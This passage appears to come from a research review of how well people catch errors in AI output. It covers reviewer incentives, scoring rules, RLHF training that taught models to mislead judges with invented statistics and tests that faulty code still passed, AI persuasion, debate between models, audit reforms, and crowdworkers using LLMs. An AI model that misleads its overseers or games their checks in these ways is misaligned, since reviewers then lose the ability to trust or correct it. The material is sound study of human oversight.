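The largest of these trials found no benefit from a bonus. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and workers said whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models make. Each worker saw ten tables, and the researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

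Half the participants learned just before starting that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of the £1.95 for the task. The offer led people to reject slightly more figures but did not improve their accuracy. The trial was large enough to detect a two-point difference in accuracy between two other groups, so it would probably have detected a bonus effect of more than a few points.

This payment was a tournament, not a proper scoring rule, because what a participant earned depended on everyone else's accuracy. It was also a weak incentive, averaging 7.5p per person, about 4% of the basic pay. If all seven tables were equally hard and only a perfect record won, someone who raised their accuracy from 67% to 77% on every table would increase their chance of a perfect record from 6% to 16%, adding 7.5p to their expected bonus. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been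 too small or seemed too hard to win, or that people may already have been doing their best at a hard task.

Extra work had a clearer effect than extra money. Participants who had to type in the right figure after rejecting one rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to judge, but this difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for other factors. The fall in rejections remained. The typing acts as a small outside stake because it makes "correct" the easier answer. The software company would create the same stake if it asked reviewers to write a fix for every change they flagged. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the figures and another correct them.

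Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger bonus in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate, some without AI help and others with material from an AI fact-checker. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. An appendix describes groups who could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right.

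| What raters saw | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 69.8% | Slightly lower |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Among raters without AI help, however, accuracy on the sentences that the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Such a gain would be useful to a principal that wants people to catch the AI's errors, but the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and this was one of several comparisons. The overall figures also imply that accuracy on the other sentences fell by about a point. These raters never saw the AI's verdict, so the bonus can't have worked by helping them resist it. Jain and colleagues suggest that the sentences the AI got wrong were also harder for people, so the bonus may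 have helped on difficult cases.

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still often followed it when it was wrong. The published regression estimates imply that they were right about 40% of the time in those cases, with or without the bonus. The bonus's effect is also harder to isolate in these comparisons, because the bonus groups with AI help worked a week later than the groups without a bonus.

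A bonus for reaching 80% accuracy is not a proper scoring rule for beliefs, and it may encourage people to rate fewer sentences. Someone who is right 69% of the time has a 40% chance of qualifying after six sentences, but only a 14% chance after 14, roughly the number raters completed in an hour. Anyone who noticed this could earn more by stopping early. Raters offered a bonus took longer over each sentence, which could reflect extra care, this incentive or both.

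### Paying people to admit doubt

A reviewer can give more right answers without becoming more willing to express doubt. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured accuracy and willingness to express doubt separately in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that would mislead the language model, so its advice was nearly always wrong.

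In the first two experiments, no money depended on the answers. People without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments (Studies 2 to 4) also varied the payment. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. People could request the AI's advice in Studies 2 and 3, while in Study 4 the advice appeared automatically.

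| Study | AI advice | Declined: unpaid, paid | Right: unpaid, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17%, 21% | 28%, 33% |
| 2 | Yes | 1%, 2% | 10%, 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32%, 41% | 28%, 27% |
| 3 | Yes | 2%, 8% | 11%, 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35%, 39% | 27%, 27% |
| 4 | Yes | 1%, 7% | 7%, 14% |

Payment raised the share of right answers by five to seven percentage points among people with AI advice. Its effect on how often they declined to answer was less consistent. In Study 2, they almost never declined, paid or not. In Studies 3 and 4, where a reminder of the payment accompanied every question, they declined about six points more often when paid, but still on only 7% or 8% of questions, compared with about 40% among paid participants without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no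 evidence of this in any of the three studies.

In Study 3, paid participants with AI advice still answered about 76% of the questions wrong and 16% right. Under the payment rule, those answers lose an average of 36 cents over six questions, nearly as much as the basic pay of £0.30. Paid participants without AI would lose about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would lose nothing.

This payment is a proper scoring rule, though not a strictly proper one. People can expect to earn the most by answering when they think their answer is more likely right than wrong, and by declining otherwise. Many participants with AI advice may therefore have followed the rule correctly but wrongly believed that their answers were likely to be right. Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and the rating did not affect their pay. Paid participants with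 AI advice gave an average rating of 73.5, although they answered only 17% of the questions correctly. Paid participants without AI averaged 37.7 and answered 33% correctly.

Answering is the right choice for someone who is 73.5% sure. The AI's advice had changed what people believed, and a scoring rule can't correct that. Among people with AI advice, payment narrowed the gap between average confidence and accuracy from about 66 points to about 56, but mostly because they got more answers right. Their average confidence fell by only about two points. A person who reported 73.5% every time and was right 17% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.46, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. These averages measure overall overconfidence. They don't show calibration at each confidence level, or whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

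Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar limit with reasoning puzzles. In their third experiment, 450 participants could consult an AI that was sometimes wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of them earned a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The bonus and feedback improved performance, but wrong AI answers still made people less accurate. Because the same participants received both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't show how much the money contributed.

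### Why the results differ

Whether people could do better by trying harder seems to matter more than the size of the bonus. Holstein and colleagues cite 2015 work by Ho and others, which found that payment for performance improves quality only on tasks where more effort produces better work. Size doesn't explain why payment helped in some trials and not in others, since a bonus worth 4% of basic pay had no effect on the emissions task and an offer to double an hour's pay did little for the fact-checkers.

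In Beck's trial, people caught 82% of figures with a misspelled number, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Spending more time on the table may not help someone who doesn't know those rules. Practice helped Jain's raters more than money did. Without AI help, their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences rose from 67.3% in one round to 74.1% in a later one, after many had gained experience, although the two rounds may also have attracted different people.

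In the film experiments, people could improve just by trusting the AI less. Payment reduced how often they asked for its advice, from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. In Studies 3 and 4, payment improved accuracy only among people who had AI advice. Payment therefore seems to have made them more cautious about the AI rather than better at remembering films. Nobody recorded whether participants looked the answers up elsewhere.

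The AI was also wrong far more often in these trials than in most working systems. Four in seven of Beck's scored figures were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have been 57% accurate, only ten points below the average. The high error rate may explain part of the sceptics' advantage. Suppose sceptics catch 75% of errors and wrongly reject 35% of correct figures, while enthusiasts catch 65% and wrongly reject 30%. At Beck's error rate, sceptics are more accurate, at 71% compared with 67%. When one figure in ten is wrong, enthusiasts are more accurate, at 70% compared with 66%, but they still miss more errors, so a company that cares mainly about missed errors might prefer the sceptics anyway.

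High error rates in trials also make bonuses look more effective than they would be at work, because reviewers gain less from reading the output when errors are rare. In the film experiments, ignoring the AI was almost always the right choice. If an AI were right 99% of the time, people who were just as cautious would mostly replace good answers with worse ones. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop admitting doubt to the same degree when the AI's advice is usually right.

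### The missing trial

None of these trials paid people for stating an accurate probability. Jain's raters reported their confidence on a four-point scale, but it didn't affect their bonus, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) explains why this limits what the results can show. The payment rule determines which answer is worth giving for each belief, so the same "yes" can reflect different beliefs under different rules. Researchers who collect beliefs under a suitable proper rule can later evaluate them with another, just as the software company can apply a new threshold to its old flags.

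*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI. Fifty-two of them paid bonuses, usually for accuracy, but only 12 discuss how incentives might have affected the results. The review cites a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen as an example of payment by the Brier score. Green and Chen told participants that the rule rewarded true estimates of risk and checked that they understood it. The study varied how participants saw an algorithm's prediction but paid them all by the same rule, so it can't show how the Brier payment affected their calibration.

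No published trial appears to have paid reviewers of AI output by a strictly proper rule and compared their calibration with that of reviewers on flat pay. The review's search ended in November 2023, so a newer trial may exist.

It isn't obvious whether reviewers paid by Brier score would do better than reviewers on a flat wage. The payment might make them read more carefully, but in the urn experiments, seeing the details of such payments pulled many people's reports towards 50%. In a queue where 1% of changes are faulty, even a small pull could leave the paid reviewers worse calibrated than those on a flat wage. A trial would therefore need some groups who see the payment formula and some who don't. It would also need many flags, because 10,000 changes at that error rate contain only about 100 errors.

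## Experiments in which the AI argues for its own answer

As the film experiments showed, a scoring rule can't correct a false belief that an AI's advice has created. If the AI under review creates such a belief in a reviewer, that is influence rather than collusion, because a colluding reviewer still suspects a fault and hides it.

Suppose that 60% of changes of a certain kind are faulty, and two reviewers each flag one such change at 2%. The first believes the chance of a fault is 60% but lies as a favour to the developer. With $5 at stake, this reviewer knows that the lie lowers the expected Brier payment by (0.6 − 0.02)² × $5, or $1.68. The second has read the AI's explanation, believes 2% and expects to earn $4.90. This reviewer will actually earn $2.12 on average, also $1.68 less than a flag of 60% would have earned, but doesn't expect the loss. If the company raises the stake to $50,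 the first reviewer's lie costs $16.80 and may no longer be worthwhile. The second reviewer still flags 2%, unless the extra money leads them to read the code more closely.

The company can still use scores to measure how the AI's explanation influences reviewers. It can ask for one flag before the reviewer sees the explanation and another afterwards, then score both against the verdict. To encourage honest reporting both times, it should base the reviewer's pay on the score of one flag, chosen at random. Paying for improvement between the two would give reviewers a reason to make the first flag less accurate on purpose.

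### Models trained to win approval

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the developers train the first model to earn higher ratings from the second. If people overlook certain kinds of errors, this training can reward the model for making them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong outputs harder to recognise. They used two models with 7 billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. They rewarded the second model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

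People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The 35 readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. The ten student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
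| Questions, ratings for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more correct. After the first kind of training, readers' judgments were less accurate than chance. The result for programs comes from only ten judges, and its p-value of 0.049 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

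Less effort doesn't explain the change, because readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. After training, its arguments were consistent and used invented statistics or selective quotations that people found convincing. The programs written after training were harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One passed every test the judges wrote but only 27% of the full set.

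### What the judges earned

Readers received $3 for a right judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, whatever confidence they stated. For programs, the payment depended on confidence. A judge chose whether the program was correct and stated 50%, 75% or 100% confidence. Let q be the judge's belief that their preferred answer is right. The expected payments were

certain: $9q + $1(1 − q) = $1 + $8q

75% confident: $4q + $2(1 − q) = $2 + $2q

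unsure: $2.

Claiming certainty pays more than claiming 75% confidence whenever q, the chance that the judge's preferred answer is correct, exceeds one in six. With only two possible answers, q is always at least one in two, so claiming certainty always pays best. A judge with no idea whether a program works earns $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting doubt. The table compares these payments with a Brier payment that has the same maximum.

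| Stated confidence | Pay in the experiment: right / wrong | Best for beliefs of | Brier pay: right / wrong | Best for beliefs of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 / $2 | None | $6.75 / $6.75 | Below 62.5% |
| 75% | $4 / $2 | None | $8.44 / $3.94 | 62.5% to 87.5% |
| 100% | $9 / $1 | 50% to 100% | $9 / $0 | Above 87.5% |

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their payment scheme is not a proper scoring rule. They wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a probability. The payment may therefore have caused some of the overconfidence about programs.

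The payment can't explain why judges did worse after the training, since it was the same for outputs from before and after it. Many judges also passed up money by reporting less than full confidence. They accepted most of the extra wrong programs with 75% confidence, although someone who really is 75% sure earns $3.50 on average by saying so and $7 by claiming certainty. Healy and Kagel's participants were similarly honest under an improper score. The clearest rise in misplaced certainty was among the readers, who accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after the training even though their pay didn't depend on confidence.

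### A challenge to the training

The main criticism since then concerns how the researchers trained the models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages off after a few hundred words. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that about 87% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that supplied the rewards never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

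Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general chatbot ratings. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They then went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. Wen's team replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, where people can't check everything.

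This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It has less bearing on how people respond to misleading outputs, because the judges in the original study did accept more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, and they reran only one of the three kinds of training. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged the model to write dense programs.

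The conditions they describe could also arise at the software company if it trained its AI to earn low flags from reviewers who can't recognise design flaws. A more reassuring explanation would then earn as much reward as a better design. Rewarding the AI according to reliable verdicts should be safer. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their outputs were correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

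### Persuaders with money at stake

Wen's models learned to persuade as a side effect of their training. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) asked a model to persuade people and compared it with humans who could earn money by persuading. In the main experiment, 888 of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and could earn money for right answers. The other 354 chatted with quiz takers and could earn money by getting them to choose an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same job for another group of quiz takers. All quiz takers with a chat partner knew that it might be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help.

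Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with 35.4% when a person did. Some would have chosen it anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of the arguments' effect.

| Who gave advice | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| A paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

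Correct advice from Claude raised accuracy by 12 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 15. At those rates, listening to Claude improves average accuracy if its advice is right more than about 55% of the time. If the advice were right 99% of the time, people who listened would be about 82% accurate, compared with 70% for those working alone. A reviewer paid for each right judgement would therefore earn more on average by listening to such an AI. But that reviewer would catch only 55% of the AI errors the company hired them to catch, instead of 70%.

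Claude's influence faded during the quiz. On the first question, people followed it about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human persuader, and this lead shrank by about one point per question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When participants stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they trusted Claude less afterwards and followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. This did not happen with human persuaders.

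Reviewers at work would have far less opportunity to become wary. Half of Claude's arguments in the quiz were for wrong answers, so a participant saw about five such arguments in ten questions. If 1% of code changes are faulty, a reviewer sees one misleading explanation in a hundred and may not recognise it.

A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a similar danger. The model's wrong advice lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. On the same types of question, it misled people more often than the human persuaders in the first experiment had, but was no better at persuading people of right answers. This comparison is weaker because the participants came from two separate experiments. Both AI models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how persuasive current models are.

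Liu, Salvi and colleagues link part of Claude's advantage to words that express complete conviction, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people. The analysis was exploratory, and other differences in style could matter too. A company could test the effect of these words by removing them from the AI's explanations for a random half of its changes and comparing reviewers' scores on the two halves.

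### Letting another AI argue back

One possible remedy is to have a second AI argue against the first. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Like Michael and colleagues' experiment with log-scored judges, theirs used debates and single-expert consultancies about stories that the judges couldn't read. Copies of one model argued both sides of each debate, and the software marked quotations as verified if they matched the story.

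Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the questions and possible answers. Judges' confidence was better calibrated after debates, though they tended to be underconfident. In debates where judges couldn't ask questions, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those were right. Letting judges question the debaters didn't improve accuracy.

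In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debate between AI models showed no such benefit. Khan and colleagues put more work into their debaters, generating 16 versions of each argument and using the one that a separate model rated most persuasive. In tests with AI judges, this selection made the judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Being more persuasive helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer, but it helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong one.

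The verified quotations were probably essential. Khan and colleagues note that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and a judge who had never read the original could not tell. Code reviewers can read the code, but a claim about how a change will behave with millions of users may be just as hard for them to check.

### How debate changes confidence

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) measured people's confidence before and after they heard the arguments. The 68 participants, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played either both debaters or a single adviser that was right half the time. The researchers collected 448 judgements in each setting.

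| Setting | Accuracy, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2%, 70.1% | 0.272, 0.231 |
| Single adviser | 61.4%, 60.0% | 0.266, 0.335 |

Participants' initial scores were slightly worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Debate improved their scores to slightly below 0.25, while the single adviser worsened them to well above it. If the software company's $5 payment had applied, listening to the single adviser would have cost a participant about 35 cents per claim, and listening to a debate would have earned them about 20 cents.

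The single adviser lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so most of the damage to the Brier score came from misplaced confidence. A company that recorded only yes-or-no judgements would hardly have noticed the damage. The average change was small because many individual changes cancelled out. Participants who started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when the adviser wrongly contradicted them, while those who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser correctly contradicted them. People could partly tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to benefit from an adviser who was right only half the time.

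The comparison between the two settings is weaker than it looks from these figures, because Rahman and colleagues didn't assign people to them at random. All 68 participants worked with the single adviser first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Selection and practice could therefore explain part of debate's advantage. The two groups had nearly the same scores before hearing any arguments, so the selected people probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

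### When the AI is usually right

In all these experiments, a single adviser was wrong half the time, much more often than an AI a company would want to use. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, chose questions on which the AI was right 75% of the time and told participants it was usually but not always right. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

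In the first study, 192 people discussed four questions each with an AI. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. These arguments helped when the AI's answer was wrong, but they didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, and they worsened the average Brier score from 0.329 to 0.376. People who hadn't read the arguments were more confident in the AI's answers, which improved their average score because the AI was usually right. The benefit when the AI was wrong comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating.

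As the example of the overconfident reviewer showed, flags with a worse Brier score can still be more useful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and the AI's explanations lead reviewers to flag the faulty ones at 2% and the sound ones at 1%. Their Brier charges add up to 9.7. The company then adds a second AI that argues against every change, and the flags rise to 50% for the faulty changes and 10% for the sound ones. The charges rise to 12.4 because the reviewers now exaggerate their doubts about sound changes, so they earn less. But with its threshold at 20%, the company now catches all ten faulty changes, when before it caught none.

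In the second study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online without using other AI. This research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The same happened among the 39 people in a second wave, who earned an extra $15 for every right answer, far more than the bonuses of a few pence or cents in most trials. It's unclear whether the bonus reduced the effect, because the instructions changed at the same time.

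Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer when they confirmed any part of it. This is a mistake if the parts that are easy to check are true whether or not the answer is right. For example, an AI's explanation of a faulty code change might correctly describe four functions and misdescribe a fifth that is hard to test. A reviewer who confirms the first four has learned almost nothing about whether the change works, but may feel that the explanation has passed a careful check.

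Half of the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. These people were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help. A separate group of ten people did their research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers, but the worst two scored 50% and 58%.

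Seeing GPT-4's answers may have made people more alike without making them more accurate on average. In the group that saw the answers but not the research questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was only four percentage points. It would have been about six if everyone had the same chance of getting each question right and made mistakes independently. Participants probably tended to get the same questions wrong. If code reviewers do too, a second or third reviewer will catch fewer errors than the company expects.

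### An opponent with the same blind spots

The second AI may miss the same errors as the first. In the debates run by Khan and Rahman, the opponents were copies of one model and presumably had the same weaknesses, yet debate still seemed to help. But the researchers told each copy which answer to defend and gave it the story or a set of sources to draw on, so an opponent could argue for the right answer without first discovering that the other answer was wrong.

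A company can tell an AI to argue against every code change, but it can't tell the AI where the fault is. If the AI doesn't notice the fault, its objections to a faulty change may be no stronger than its objections to a sound one. Similarly, when Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong, they found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

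Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A good critic makes a convincing case against 80 of these and against 45 of the 900 sound ones. A reviewer who relies on the critic and knows these rates should report a 64% chance of a fault for each of the 125 changes with convincing objections, and 2.3% for each of the rest. Now suppose the critic shares many of the first AI's blind spots and makes a convincing case against only 32 of the faulty changes.

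| | Critic with different blind spots | Critic with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes with a convincing objection | 80 | 32 |
| Chance of a fault after a convincing objection | 64% | 42% |
| Chance of a fault without one | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| Faulty changes below the 20% threshold | 20 | 68 |

If reviewers still think the critic is as good as the first one, they will flag 923 changes as having a 2.3% chance of being faulty, when 7.4% of them are. They are reporting honestly, but the lack of a good objection has misled them. The company releases 48 more faulty changes a week than it would with the better critic, which costs an extra $38,400 at $800 each. If the engineers test a random 5% of the changes with low flags, they should find about three errors a week instead of the one expected from the flags. That is enough to reveal the problem within a few weeks, provided the engineers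 don't have the same blind spots.

Using a model from another developer may help less than the company hopes, since large models often make the same mistakes regardless of who built them. Giving the critic different evidence may work better. For example, the critic could run the changed program on old customer data and show the reviewer any result that differs from before. The reviewer could then check that result directly, much as Khan's judges could rely on verified quotations.

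The company should also measure how often the critic finds real faults, using past errors that the engineers discovered in random tests. Planted errors could make the critic look better than it is, because a copy of the AI might easily spot a fault inserted on purpose and still miss the kind that the AI makes by itself.

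## Evidence from audits, crowdwork and peer review

Unlike the judges in the persuasion and debate experiments, reviewers at work often have a reason to please the people they review, who may pay their fee, give them their next contract or return a favour. The best evidence on how this affects their reports comes from audits of textile factories.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For most of the plants they studied, the requirement meant hiring a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The regulator is the principal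 and the auditors are the reviewers, although the auditors report measurements rather than probabilities.

Under the existing safeguards, auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for $200 to $300. Plants paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

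The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers changed the audits at 233 of them, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat $900 from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

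Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced visits to some of the plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that airborne particles from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, and just under it (75% to 100% of the limit) at 73%. The colleges found them over the limit at 59% of the plants and just under it at only 19%.

The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying to help a plant has no reason to overstate its pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one. So auditors may have made some of the false reports to avoid work rather than to protect their clients, but the experiment can't show how many.

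The regression estimates for all pollutants imply roughly the following shares of readings within the limit.

| Source of the reading | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but auditors working under it still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

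In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change. Over the whole experiment, a firm working under both systems was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant than at other plants. The estimate is less certain when the researchers compare each reading with its back-check (p = 0.12), because far fewer readings have one.

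About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be chance. The rise was small because the most polluting plants made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations, so these plants faced the worst punishment if auditors reported honestly.

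A few control plants with extremely high readings make the estimate larger. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings are real, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very high.

The calculations for the software company leave out how honest flags might affect the AI's developer. If these flags lead to penalties, the developer has a reason to reduce the AI's errors. This depends on the company acting on the flags, just as Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant or cut off its electricity.

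### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately and expected some parts to be useless alone. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, whatever the back-checks found. Without back-checks, a plant could still secretly pay a randomly assigned auditor, as in Tirole's theory of bribed supervisors.

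The accuracy bonus started a year after the rest of the reform, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. The pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when the bonus began. The jump was 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend and the control plants. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonus independently improved reporting.

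Other things changed at the same time, however. The researchers reassigned auditors to plants, and the number of firms working under the reform rose from 18 to 27. To explain the bonus, they also showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, so the auditors received feedback along with the incentive. The jump was in reported pollution, which isn't quite the same as accuracy. The control plants had no back-checks in the first year, so the researchers couldn't compare how errors changed in the two groups.

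The back-checks may also have improved reporting on their own. After a surprise visit to one of its control plants, an audit firm tended to report more accurately at other control plants, where no bonus was on offer. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

The bonus, which was not a proper scoring rule, ranked auditors by accuracy and paid the best half $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the last quarter $700. With about six submitted audits per firm, falling from the top group to the bottom would have cost a typical firm around $2,100. But if every auditor had understated pollution by the same amount, their ranks and pay would have stayed the same, as they would under a competitive rule for error flags. The published formula also averages signed differences, so a reading too high for one pollutant could offset one too low for another.

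These flaws evidently didn't ruin the scheme. A company copying it would still need something like the back-checks, which were easier to do in Gujarat. A college could return to the same chimney within two weeks and measure the same pollutant, whereas a design flaw in a code change may not show for years. The experiment therefore supports removing the reviewer's outside stake and checking at random where a reliable check exists. It provides no evidence on whether a Brier payment makes probabilities better calibrated.

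### AI use by crowdworkers

Reviewers with nothing to gain from the verdict may still submit an AI's answer as their own to save time. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise extracts from medical papers. They recorded keystrokes and trained software to recognise ChatGPT's writing, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Zhang and colleagues cite this result as a reason for developing their scoring method, which allows for AI use.

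A larger follow-up by Veselovsky and others, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the rate of LLM use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use LLMs and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. This is encouraging for a company that can't afford elaborate payments, although these measures didn't eliminate the problem.

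Survey workers report similar behaviour. For *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed people on the research platform Prolific, and 34% said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. Some people may not admit it, so the true rate could be higher. Later in 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents. That result shows that the usual checks no longer work against a capable AI, but it doesn't measure how many people use one.

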